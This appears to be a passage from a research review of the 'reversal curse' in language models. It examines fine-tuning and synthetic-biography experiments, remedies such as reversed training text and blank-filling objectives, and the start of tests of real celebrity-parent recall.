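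Size made no visible difference within a family. GLM scores zero at 2B and 10B, as Llama does at 7B and 13B. Doubling the pretraining text of the 1.4B model also left its score on name-first facts at zero. However, a model could improve gradually while its accuracy stays at zero. Only the GPT-3 log-probabilities could reveal such progress, and they show no improvement with size. The later replications are therefore good evidence that models fail to recall facts in reverse, but they add little support for the strong claim that models learn nothing in that direction.

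The evidence is also less varied than the number of rows suggests, because most of them use invented celebrities. If models score badly on that data partly because certain names never follow descriptions, every repetition will have the same flaw. Ma and colleagues' data has it too, since the answer in forward training on "the husband of Alice" is always a husband and never a wife. Pretraining data also mentions many people with everyday names like Alice and Bob, and the model's existing associations with those names may compete with the new ones.

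### Reverse scores above zero

The 2.3% and 4.0% in Golovneva and colleagues' results are for questions that give a name and ask for a description. They marked an answer as correct if the expected text appeared anywhere in the first 64 tokens of the output. This is more lenient than requiring an exact match on the whole answer, and it leaves room for a model to write more than one description. Choosing at random among thirty descriptions would give 3.3%, so 4.0% is close to guessing. If there were 300 test questions, as in the original experiment, the difference between 3.3% and 4.0% is two answers. Lenient marking probably also helps explain why forward scores on name-first facts were 75% to 80% in this study, compared with 50% for GPT-3-175B.

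Mistral's 5.2% needs a different explanation. Kitouni and colleagues built their test, WikiReversal, from Wikipedia passages in which the entities and the relations between them are labeled. One passage describes Agostino Magliani, an Italian financier, as a native of Laurino. The forward question is where Magliani was born, and the reverse question is who was born in Laurino. The researchers removed questions with more than one answer in the dataset. They fine-tuned Mistral on all the passages and 80% of the forward and reverse questions, then tested it on the remaining questions.

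These are real facts, so Mistral's pretraining data may have included them in either order. Its reverse accuracy was already about 5% when fine-tuning began, which suggests that training on the passages added little. But Kitouni and colleagues also trained a model with about 100 million parameters from scratch on the same material, so earlier pretraining can't explain its scores of 14% on forward questions and 4.3% on reverse ones.

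Some of the forward passages probably also give a model practice in the reverse direction. A pair counts as forward if the first entity appears before the second, even when the first appears again later. For example, the passage about Mohammad Ali Araki contains his title, Grand Ayatollah, and then mentions him again by surname, so a model trained on it gets some practice at predicting his name after the title. Some questions may also give away part of the answer. Birth names make up about 12% of the relations in the dataset, and a person's full birth name often contains most of the name people know them by.

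In a second version of the WikiReversal experiment, the researchers divided the forward and reverse questions into training and test sets independently. For most of the reverse test questions, the training set therefore contained the forward question about the same fact. That question also puts the name first, so it doesn't supply the missing order. Mistral's reverse accuracy was still 9.0% in this version, compared with 5.2% when both questions about a test fact were absent from training. The small model's score rose from 4.3% to 6.2%. The models may have learned a little in the reverse direction, or training may have generally raised the probability of names that occur in the training questions. There is no comparison with wrong names to distinguish these explanations.

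A translation test in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* raises a similar problem. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-7b on 100 translations from Chinese into English, then gave it the English phrases and asked for the Chinese. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 63%. Llama-7b evidently knew many of these translations already, and the training sentences may have taught it what sort of answer to give. With only 100 items, a twelve-point rise is also not far outside what chance could produce.

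### Sizes that remain untested

GPT-3-175B, from 2020, is still the largest model of known size in any of these fine-tuning tests. The next largest is Llama-30B, which appears only in the instruction experiment. No open model above 13B has been put through the fine-tuning test on the celebrity data. The newer models of known size are small, with 1 billion parameters for Llama-3.2 and 4 billion for Gemma 3. Google has not published the sizes of Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Chaudhry and colleagues used, so the two models' failures can't be related to model size.

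This leaves out large models with recent pretraining, which are the most likely to behave differently. Models might learn from ordinary text that people state facts in either order, and apply this to new facts, but only after far more pretraining than GPT-3 had. The flat results up to 175B parameters make this less likely but do not rule it out. A useful test would fine-tune one recent model family at several sizes, up to hundreds of billions of parameters, and compare the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect names that had appeared equally often as answers.

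## Training from scratch on synthetic biographies

Most of the models in the fine-tuning tests had finished pretraining before researchers taught them invented facts. A model may store facts learned this late differently from facts it learns while its general ability to store and retrieve them is still developing. If so, the zero scores on reverse questions could result from teaching the facts late rather than from next-token training itself.

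Training from scratch removes this doubt, because the weights start random and the invented facts are the pretraining data. The main experiment of this kind is Allen-Zhu and Li's study of synthetic biographies.

### 100,000 invented people

Each person has a three-part name and six attributes. A program draws the names and attributes independently at random, except that the company determines the city where the person works.

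| Attribute | Value for Anya Briar Forger | Possible values | People per value, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | October 2, 1996 | 67,200 | 1.5 |
| Birth city | Princeton, NJ | 200 | 500 |
| University | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 300 | 333 |
| Major | Communications | 100 | 1,000 |
| Company | Meta Platforms | 263 | 380 |
| Company city | Menlo Park, CA | Fixed by the company | – |

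Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and the program picks each sentence's wording from about fifty templates. One begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." In the basic version, the other five sentences use "she" instead of her name, so her name never follows any of her attributes.

The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on these biographies for 80,000 steps, each with 96 sequences of 512 tokens. That is about 39,000 tokens per person, enough to go through each biography several hundred times.

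The model also has to learn to answer questions, so the researchers split the people into two halves and trained the model on questions and answers about one half only. They then asked the same questions about the other half, whose biographies the model had seen. In one version, they trained the model on the questions after pretraining, using LoRA fine-tuning. In the other, they mixed questions and biographies from the start.

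After pretraining on five differently worded biographies per person, each with its sentences in random order, the fine-tuned model answered 96.6% of forward questions about the test half. With one biography per person, it answered only 9.7%, although mixing the questions into the training data from the start raised this to over 85%. The way a fact appears in pretraining therefore strongly affects whether a model can use it later, which is a good reason not to rely on fine-tuning tests alone.

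### Ten reverse questions

Allen-Zhu and Li call the reverse test inverse search. They wrote five questions that give attributes and ask for a person, each with one version asking for the first name and another asking for the full name. The middle column of the table shows the chance that at least one other person fits the description, calculated from the number of possible attribute values.

| Attributes in the question | Chance that someone else fits | Accuracy, first name and full name |
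|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 77% | Near zero |
| Birth date and birth city | 0.7% | Near zero |
| Major, university and company | 1.3% | Near zero |
| Major, university, company and birth city | Below 0.01% | Near zero |
| All six | Practically none | Near zero |

Both kinds of question training gave the same result. In slides for a conference talk, Allen-Zhu and Li report 0% accuracy for the full name when the question includes all six attributes.

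Ambiguity can't explain this. The birth-date question is the only one that often has several right answers, and choosing at random among the people with the right birth date would still give the expected person about half the time.

The first-name questions also avoid the celebrity data's bias against names that never followed a description. The 100,000 people share only 400 first names, so each name is the correct answer for about 125 people in the half used for question training. The model has therefore been trained to answer "Anya" for other people with that name before it is tested on a new one.

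This balance should make exact match more sensitive than it was in the celebrity test. If the model had no other reason to prefer one first name over another, even a slight advantage for the correct name would make it the top choice. But a model that has memorised the answers for 50,000 people may confidently name someone with similar attributes, which could hide a weak association with the correct name.

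Guessing among 400 names would succeed 0.25% of the time, or for about 125 of the 50,000 test people. With that many questions, a score of 0.4% would be well above chance, but most people would still call it near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li don't compare their scores with chance or report log-probabilities, so their results don't rule out a very small amount of reverse learning.

### Why six attributes don't lead to Anya

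The model fails even the easiest of the ten tasks, which gives all six attributes and asks only for the first name. It fails because the name comes first in each pretraining biography. The text before "Anya", for example, is the end of another person's biography, chosen at random. That text doesn't help predict who comes next, so the model can do no better than give all 400 first names about the same probability.

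The model then learns to predict "October" after "Anya Briar Forger was born on", "Princeton" after her name and birth date, and so on through the last attribute, "Menlo Park". As with Daphne Barrington and her film, training never makes the name more likely to follow any of the attributes.

The model could in principle answer from its forward knowledge by checking each of the 100,000 names for matching attributes. But it would have to do this before writing the first word of its answer, and a 12-layer network has no obvious way to do so.

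Training on the questions doesn't teach the model to get from Anya's attributes to her name either. Suppose Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, another of the invented people, is in the half used for training. The model can memorise "Sabrina" as the answer that follows her attributes, but it learns nothing about Anya from this. When the researchers mixed the questions into pretraining, the model saw facts about 50,000 people in both orders, far more than the thirty in the original celebrity test. It still didn't learn to reverse the facts about the other people.

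### Rewording and reordering the biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the reverse test with sixteen versions of the biographies, which varied in wording, number of biographies per person, sentence order and pronoun use. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero with all of them, including the version that had raised forward accuracy to 96.6%.

Changing the order of the sentences did help with another kind of question. When biographies always gave the company before its city, a model could answer "Which company and where did Anya work for?" with 98% accuracy, but only 5% if it had to give the city first, according to Allen-Zhu and Li's slides. Shuffling the sentences gave the model both orders of company and city, and both forms of the question became easy. The name still always came before the attributes, however, and the model did not learn to produce the name from them.

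Some of the sixteen versions replace every "she" with the full name. The second sentence then begins with "Anya Briar Forger" straight after her birth date, so the name follows an attribute. By Evans's definition on LessWrong, such a text contains both orders. Reverse accuracy was still near zero, probably because the model can predict the second "Anya" by copying the first, without learning anything from the date. Repeating a name later in a passage therefore seems to give much less practice in the reverse direction than the definition implies. Reverse accuracy probably depends on whether the attribute comes before the *first* mention of the name.

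### More people and larger models

The researchers also trained Llama and Mistral architectures from random weights to check that the result was not specific to GPT-2. The largest models had 24 layers and roughly half a billion parameters, about 5.5 times as many as the original model. They also increased the number of people to as many as 5 million and expanded the templates to allow more than 15 billion ways to write each biography. The reverse results were almost identical to GPT-2's.

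These repeats make it unlikely that the model failed because it had seen too few people or too few wordings. They are weaker evidence about model size, because half a billion parameters is small next to GPT-3-175B and no experiment of this kind has pretrained a model that large. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that further scaling is generally unnecessary because the data is clean and the models have trained on it for long enough. That is reasonable for storing facts, but a larger model might still generalise from them differently.

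### Moving the name

Reverse accuracy did improve in four further versions of the biographies, which move the name later. One begins "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gives Anya's name at the start of the second sentence. Another delays the name until the third sentence. The remaining two put it at the end, after all six attributes, and one of them also shuffles the sentences.

This condition uses the same network, questions and people as before, so it serves as a control. It rules out the possibility that the model failed earlier because the questions were impossible to understand or the names too hard to produce. Putting the fact in the prompt served the same purpose in the celebrity test, but here the model has to recall the answer from its weights.

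Allen-Zhu and Li don't count the improvement as successful inverse search. When the biography gives the birth date before the name, a question that goes from birth date to name follows the training order, which makes it a forward question in the terms used for the celebrity test. The improvement shows that a model can learn to go from attributes to a name, provided its training text about that person gives the attributes first.

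### A study of family relations

A biography test leaves open whether a model fails because of the order of the words or because it doesn't grasp how a relation and its inverse fit together. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tried to separate the two. (The first author is not the Zhu whose group analysed the one-token model.)

The training text describes groups of three invented people. Each group has one relation with an inverse (father and son, husband and wife, or uncle and niece), one symmetric relation (friend, brother or spouse) and a job for each person. For most groups, the text states both relations from both sides, for example that A is the husband of B and that B is the wife of A. For 500 test groups, it states each relation from only one side. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on several shuffled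 paragraphs about each group, then fine-tuned them on questions about the fully described groups.

One test group contains Gregory and Noah, and the text states only that Gregory is Noah's husband. (The program assigns names without regard to gender.) Two questions about them each change one thing. The scores are the approximate best results for 12-layer models trained with 2,000 fully described groups.

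| Question | Relation word | Order of names | Best accuracy on such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the wife of Gregory? | Inverse of the one in the text | Same as in the sentence | Above 95% |
| Who is the husband of Noah? | Same as in the text | Reversed | About 50% |

The model did better on the question that requires an inference than on the one that only reverses a stated fact. Accuracy was also far lower when the names were reversed in symmetric relations. Since a relation such as "friend" has no separate inverse to learn, trouble with inverses alone would not explain this drop. In each direction, accuracy was about the same for symmetric relations as for inverse ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reversal failures come mainly from word order.

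The models also applied the relations to people who appeared nowhere in training. For example, given a prompt saying that Douglas is the wife of Eric, a model had to complete "Eric is the husband of". With 10,000 fully described groups and ten paragraphs about each, accuracy was 95.0% for inverse relations and 97.0% for symmetric ones. With one paragraph per group, it was 13.5% and 18.7%, respectively.

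The model could have earned its high score on "Who is the wife of Gregory?" without understanding the word "wife." In the test groups, each person comes first in at most one sentence about a relation, so the model could simply give the name that came after Gregory's. The researchers acknowledge a similar shortcut in the prompt test, which names only a few people. Neither shortcut helps with the reversed question, so the effect of order remains.

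### Why reverse accuracy reached 50%

An accuracy of 50% in the reverse direction is far above anything in the biography study, but it doesn't contradict the strong claim, because the names keep their order only within a sentence. The researchers shuffled the sentences, so about half the paragraphs about Gregory and Noah mention Noah first, for instance by starting with his job. In those paragraphs, the model has to predict "Gregory" with "Noah" already in the text.

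This trains the model in the reverse direction, and it may be enough for the model to learn which three people belong together. A model that learned only this grouping would have two candidates for Noah's husband and pick the right one half the time. The match with the observed score may be a coincidence, but the result is not evidence against the strong claim. A cleaner experiment would put each test sentence in its own document.

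### Including both orders

Zhu and colleagues also report that the accuracy gap between the questions they label forward and reverse nearly disappears when the training text contains both orders. They tested this on jobs, using one template that puts the job first ("chef is the job of" someone) and three that put the person first.

Both kinds of question, "What is the job of Gregory?" and "Gregory's job is what?", give the person and ask for the job. The near-equal scores show that the model can handle a change in wording, but neither kind of question tests whether it can name a person when given the job. That would have been hard to test with this data, since there are only 300 jobs and the test groups alone contain 1,500 people.

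The biographies with the name moved are therefore better evidence that training text in the needed order makes recall possible. The text apparently has to state each fact in the order a later question requires, since examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

### Limits of the synthetic text

Both studies use small models, and Zhu and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once. They also sampled answers at random instead of taking the most probable one, which adds noise to the scores. When they further trained a pretrained GPT-2, it also learned to complete inverse relations in a prompt, reaching 99% with 50,000 groups. But they didn't compare forward and reverse recall in that model, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary pretraining makes a difference.

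The biographies are also harder to reverse than a typical fact about a celebrity. A film title or an unusual job description can identify someone by itself, but thousands of invented people share Anya's major, university, birth city or company, so a model would often have to combine several of these details to find her. The birth-date question comes closest to identifying her by a single detail, and the models failed it too.

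A more serious limitation is the uniform order of the text. In the main experiments, every biography starts with the name, so the only examples of a fact coming before the name are the training questions, which all follow a few fixed patterns. The order varies much more in real text. One article may introduce a scientist by name, while another begins with the discovery.

Allen-Zhu and Li call inverse search impossible regardless of model size, data or training method. Their experiments support this for models of up to about half a billion parameters trained on biographies that begin with the name. They also put reverse questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained on varied text, but they could not control the order in which those models had seen each fact.

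## Changes to training that let models answer in reverse

If models fail to reverse facts because training never includes predicting the first entity from the second, then adding that prediction should remove the failure, and taking it away should bring the failure back. Researchers have tried both, so their remedies also help test this explanation.

### Which weights a forward fact changes

Jeon and colleagues analyze how one forward fact affects a one-layer model. As in the one-token model described earlier, a table stores weights W[x → y] that measure how strongly x supports predicting y. The model scores a candidate next token by adding up the weights to it from all the tokens on its left, each multiplied by that token's share of attention.

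When the model trains on "A is B", gradient descent raises the probability of B after text containing A. If a is the attention on A, one step changes the weights in proportion to these amounts:

- W[A → B] rises by a × (1 − P(B))
- W[A → C] falls by a × P(C), for every other token C
- W[B → anything] does not change

Answering the reverse question depends on the weight W[B → A]. Training on text where A comes before B doesn't change this weight, because B is not yet in the text when the model predicts A. Jeon and colleagues prove that, for a two-token sequence and weights that start at zero, the probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of A after B stays at one divided by the vocabulary size, however long training lasts.

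In ordinary text, something usually follows B, often a full stop. Learning to predict that full stop slightly lowers the weight from B to A, W[B → A], and the weights from B to all other names.

Because deep networks share weights between predictions, a forward fact could still give its reverse an indirect push.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that stores its table of weights as the product of two matrices. Gradient descent on such a product favours tables with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values), and this bias can indirectly fill in entries that no training example involves.

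When a model is trained only on forward facts, from wives to their husbands, the block of the table that leads from husbands back to wives stays at zero. The model therefore gives every wife the same score when asked for Bob's wife.

The researchers' remedy is to add sentences that link each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences contain no new facts, but they change which table has the smallest norm. A simplified case with one couple shows why. Let the weight from Alice to Bob be 1 and the reverse weight be x:

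| Training data | Weights fixed by the data | Nuclear norm | Smallest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | Alice → Bob = 1, self-links = 0 | 1 + x | x = 0 |
| Forward fact and identity bridge | Alice → Bob = 1, self-links = 1 | √(5 − 2x + x²) | x = 1 |

The formulas hold for x between 0 and 1. With the self-links present, the preference for a small norm increases the reverse weight. Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of couples, with the relation words included.

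They then tested the remedy by fine-tuning Llama-3.2 on their 100 randomly paired couples. The training questions asked for the name of Alice's husband (Bob), the wife of Alice's husband (Alice) and the name of Bob (Bob). No training text put Bob before Alice. When asked for the wife of Bob, the model answered correctly nearly 50% of the time, compared with about 0% after training on forward facts alone and 1% for guessing among the wives. This is probably because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" lead to the same name, so the model applies what it has learned about Alice's husband to Bob.

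This is the best evidence that a model can recall a reversed fact without training on text in that order, but the effect is fragile. With the plain wording "The name of Alice is Alice", the real model never learned to reverse. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but 10% for names of three tokens. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training. For their main experiments, the researchers used the setting with the highest test accuracy, so 50% is probably a little too high. Many of the errors may come from copying the name in the question (answering that Bob's wife is Bob), a shortcut that the data encourages.

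### Reversed copies of the text

A more direct remedy, used by Golovneva and colleagues, is to add a reversed copy of the ordinary training text and apply next-token training to both. They compared several ways of making the copy. One example is a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth that ends with his mother's name. Reversing the order of its words gives a copy that begins "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Entity-preserving reversal keeps names intact, so the copy begins "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends "born was Cruise". A third method cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks.

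The researchers tested these copies by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on invented celebrities:

| Fine-tuning text | Name first: forward | Name first: reverse | Description first: forward | Description first: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 80.3% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| With entity-preserving copies | 79.0% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 6.0% |
| With random chunks of up to 25 tokens | 78.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |

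Forward accuracy barely changed, so the reversed copies did not improve the model across the board. The reverse scores also fit the proposed cause. Entity-preserving copies keep names intact but scramble descriptions, and they help only when the answer is a name. Copies that reverse the order of random chunks help with both names and descriptions, and those chunks are often long enough to hold a whole description. Reversing single words or tokens adds only two or three points to reverse accuracy.

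The same group's tests on synthetic biographies are even more specific. They gave the model all six attributes and asked for either the person's full name or the last name alone:

| Pretraining text | Full name | Last name alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| With word-reversed copies | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| With entity-preserving copies | 99.0% | 0.3% |

In a word-reversed biography of Anya Briar Forger, the first part of her name after the attributes is "Forger", while in an entity-preserving copy it is "Anya". The model can start a name only with the part that came first in training, so after training on entity-preserving copies it must write the first name before it can give the last name. It seems to have learned to predict particular words after the attributes, with little general knowledge of who has them.

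Even models trained on the successful copies had near-zero accuracy when the question gave only a birth date. Golovneva and colleagues suggest the model links the name to the attributes as a group, because the name comes after the whole list in the reversed biographies.

Reversed copies could also teach a model to reverse relations that hold in only one direction. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains of three entities, in which B has one neighbour before it and another after it. When nothing marked the copies as reversed, the model gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time. Adding a marker around each reversed sequence cut this to zero. In natural language, the strange grammar of backward text may serve as a marker.

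### Reversed text in pretraining

Golovneva and colleagues also added reversed copies of the text to pretraining, on a much larger scale than in any of the synthetic experiments. The controls were the two 1.4-billion-parameter models from their fine-tuning tests, which were trained on 2 trillion and 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The reverse-trained models were trained on the same 1 trillion tokens once forwards and once backwards, so they matched the 2-trillion-token control in computation and the 1-trillion-token control in data.

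The researchers then asked about real celebrities and their parents, without fine-tuning. They sampled up to ten answers per question and counted a success if any was correct.

| Pretraining | Parent question, 1 answer | Parent question, 10 answers | Child question, 1 answer | Child question, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 trillion tokens | 1.6% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 0.4% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
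| Forwards and backwards, some names intact | 0.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Forwards and backwards, random chunks | 1.2% | 4.5% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

Training on reversed text improved results on the child questions, even compared with the model trained on twice as much ordinary text. Keeping names intact during reversal helped most, although the researchers had the resources to do this for only 5% of the reversed data and reversed the rest word by word.

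Still, the result is weaker than "solving the reversal curse in pretraining" would suggest. The control models had learned so few of these facts that they did about equally badly in both directions, which left hardly any gap to close. The experiment shows that reversed text helps a small model learn some facts it would otherwise miss, but not what would happen in a large model that answers most parent questions correctly.

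The random-chunk model seems to do only slightly worse on general tasks than a model trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. It averaged 48.8% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for that control and 47.5% for a control trained on 1 trillion tokens. A developer who has run out of text would gain something from training on the same text in reverse, but less than from new text.

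### Letting a model write the reversals

Lampinen and colleagues put training documents into a language model's prompt, had it write down what followed from them, including reversed statements in normal English, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on this data, Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well on the reverse questions as it had with the whole dataset in its prompt.

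The method works because models easily reverse facts given in context. It uses the reversals they produce as training text, so the model never has to reverse a fact stored only in its weights. Someone must decide in advance which inferences to write down, which is easy for a test of reversal but much harder for a general corpus.

### Filling in blanks

Blank-filling changes what the model has to predict without changing the order of the text. If the gap in a sentence covers "Daphne Barrington", the model has to predict her name from the description that follows, even though the sentence still puts the name first. This separates the effect of text order from the effect of the predictions the model is trained to make. Reversed copies and added inferences can't separate them because both change the training text.

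*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* made this comparison by fine-tuning GLM on the invented celebrities with each objective, using the same settings.

| Model | Training objective | Forward question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next-token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-2B | Blank-filling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B | Next-token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-10B | Blank-filling | 63.3% | 74.0% |

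The clearest evidence about cause in these studies comes from training a model to predict names from descriptions. Reverse accuracy rises from zero to about 80%, while the network, the sentences and their order stay the same.

GLM was pretrained on blank-filling, which might have been necessary for the result, so the researchers adapted the objective to Llama, which was not. During fine-tuning they let each token attend to the text before and after it, hid 15% of the tokens, and used ordinary next-token training for half of the steps. Reverse accuracy rose from zero to 68.3% for the 7B model and 71.7% for the 13B model. At test time both models generated text from left to right as usual.

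Neither GLM nor the adapted Llama learned to reverse description-first facts, where the answer is a description. Llama's average probability for the correct description rose, but the number of exact matches hardly changed. The researchers suspect that pretrained models treat a person as having many possible descriptions and so spread probability across them. The length of the answer may also matter, since training on Golovneva and colleagues' reversed copies also failed for descriptions until the chunks were long enough to contain them.

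The benefits were much smaller on practical tasks. Accuracy on mathematics problems that ask for a missing starting value rose from 5.3% to 6.5%. In the translation test described earlier, correct answers rose from 63 to 69 out of 100, which could easily be chance.

### Predicting in every order

Training that hides a fixed 15% of the tokens rarely hides all of a long answer. For a four-token name, the chance is 0.15⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. In the other cases, the model can see part of the name, which helps it predict the rest. Kitouni and colleagues instead drew a new rate r between 0 and 100% for each example. This raises the chance of hiding all four tokens to 1 in 5, the average of r⁴ over that range, although high rates also hide much of the description.

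With a random rate, the model practises predicting any part of a text from any other part. Kitouni and colleagues show that this is equivalent to averaging the training loss over every order in which a model could predict the tokens. They compared it with other objectives on increasingly realistic data. Each cell gives forward accuracy, then reverse accuracy, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Data | Next-token | Next-token with token-reversed copies | Blanks at a fixed rate | Blanks at a random rate |
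|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of symbols | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 21% / 22% | 100% / 100% |
| Biographies (birth date and full name) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 8% / – | 100% / 68% |
| WikiReversal | 14% / 4.3% | – | 3.4% / 2.7% | 11% / 7.9% |

The researchers used different network designs for different objectives, which could have confounded the comparison, but they report consistent results when they repeated it with a single design.

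The 68% for biographies is notable because training on reversed copies had failed on birth dates. Random blanks sometimes hide the other attributes but leave the birth date visible, which trains the model to use the date alone. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because Kitouni and colleagues used 10,000 invented people instead of 100,000, so far fewer of them shared a birth date. Reverse accuracy rose slowly and kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

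The advantage nearly disappears on WikiReversal's real passages. Random-rate training raised reverse accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered forward accuracy by 3 points, so almost half of the reduction in the gap came from worse forward performance. Kitouni and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the training objective, since predicting a distant word from scattered context is much harder than predicting the next one. Perfect results on a symbol task may therefore be a poor predictor of how a method would perform for a large model trained on ordinary text.

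### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models apply the same kind of training at the scale of a modern language model. They learn to restore text with a random share of its tokens hidden, and they generate by starting with everything hidden and filling it in over several steps. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA and Dream, and three autoregressive models on facts in one order. The table gives reverse accuracy:

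| Training facts | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Qwen-3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Child, then parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| T-REx (entities and descriptions) | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The parents and children are real people from Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data, so they may have appeared in any of the models' pretraining data. That could explain Llama's 15.9% and might account for part of the diffusion models' scores. Pretraining data also differs between the models, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with GLM. But the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily while LLaDA was trained only on forward facts, which suggests it was learning the reverse direction from them.

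It is not obvious why hiding part of a sentence during training should help a model answer in reverse. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to predict A when B is on its right, but in a reverse question B is to the left of the answer. Practice with one arrangement does not necessarily help with the other.

Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer by how transformers handle position. In most current designs, the distance between two tokens affects how much attention one pays to the other, but not the information that passes between them. Blank-filling therefore raises the weight W[B → A], the one that next-token training leaves alone, and the model can use it wherever B appears. To test this, they trained one-layer diffusion models on pairs of letters in sequences of ten tokens, changing only how the model represents position:

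| How the model represents position | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector for each position, mixed into the token's content | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Rotation that depends on distance (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Penalty on attention that depends on distance (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

An autoregressive model of similar size scored 99.8% forward and 0.00% in reverse. The training objective thus determines whether the model is trained to predict A from B at all, but the network's design strongly affects how well that training carries over to a question in the other order.

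### Taking the prediction away again

If models fail in reverse because training never makes them predict the first entity from the second, then removing that prediction from a successful objective should make them fail again. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this on two methods. The first was ordinary blank-filling, with BERT as the pretrained model. The second keeps next-token training but puts a copy of the sentence with gaps before the full sentence, so that an autoregressive model such as Gemma 3 sometimes has to write the first entity with only the second visible to its left. In both cases, they stopped hiding the first entity but still hid the relation and the second entity.

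| Data | Blank-filling | Next-token with gapped copies | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Access to words on both sides is therefore not enough. When the gapped copies always left the first entity, A, visible, the model still had to write A as part of the full sentence, but it could copy it from the earlier text. Reverse recall apparently requires practice at producing A from B when A is not there to copy.

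The zero result for the celebrities could also come from the bias against names that are never answers in training. The symbol data largely avoids this bias.

In a further experiment, the researchers never hid the second entity, and the blank-filling model scored 0% on the forward question, although it had seen the answer in every training example. So the same failure can occur even when the question follows the order of the text.

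Practice at predicting the first entity was not always enough, either. On the symbol data, blank-filling worked reliably only if training hid the first entity at some times and the second at others. Results with fixed-rate blanks also varied. BERT reached 86.4% with a rate of 15%, but Kitouni and colleagues' models did badly with fixed rates, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that BERT-like models failed on biographies. Coda-Forno and colleagues started from a pretrained BERT, which may explain some of the difference.

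### One fact or two

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a film can usually use the same knowledge to name either the film or its director. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether models that had learned to reverse also use one representation for both directions. They compared a model's internal states when it produces B after "A >" and A after "B <", where ">" and "<" stand for a relation and its inverse. The states were far apart, and the blank-filling model represented the reverse of a fact much like an unrelated fact.

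Distance alone is weak evidence, because the two states have to produce different answers and would probably differ even if both drew on one stored fact. The researchers therefore tested whether the states of a fact and its reverse differed in a consistent way. They trained a linear classifier on the differences between pairs of states to separate fact-and-reverse pairs from other pairs. With gapped copies, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts, and with blank-filling it mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, but note that the classifier could have missed a nonlinear link.

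After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They produced the first entity only where it was correct, so they had learned more than an association between the two words.

If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, training with reversed copies or blank-filling lets it answer in reverse for the facts covered by teaching each one in both directions. The model doesn't gain a general ability to reverse what it learns, so even after such pretraining it can still fail on new facts learned through ordinary next-token training. Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that the common practice of computing the fine-tuning loss only on answers may leave a model unable to recall information that appeared only in the questions.

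A method would be a better candidate for fixing the reversal curse if it helped a model recall facts in reverse that it was never trained to predict in reverse. The identity bridge comes closest to this, but so far only for short names and one small model.

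## Asking about real celebrities and their parents

In Experiment 2, Berglund and colleagues asked existing models, without further training, about real celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

### Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer

The team took the 1,000 most popular people on the film and television database IMDb in June 2023 and asked GPT-4 to name each person's mother and father. For example, when asked "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", GPT-4 answered "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", so Cruise and Pfeiffer became a child-parent pair. The team collected 1,573 such pairs for the next step.

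The researchers then put each parent's name into a new prompt, such as "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer." (The paper's introduction and most later accounts word the question as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?") They asked GPT-4 each question ten times at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once.

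Each prompt began with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the answer was unknown or not applicable. Three worked examples followed: Malia Obama as a child of Barack Obama, Maye Musk as Elon Musk's mother, and "I don't know" for Kathy Pratt's mother.

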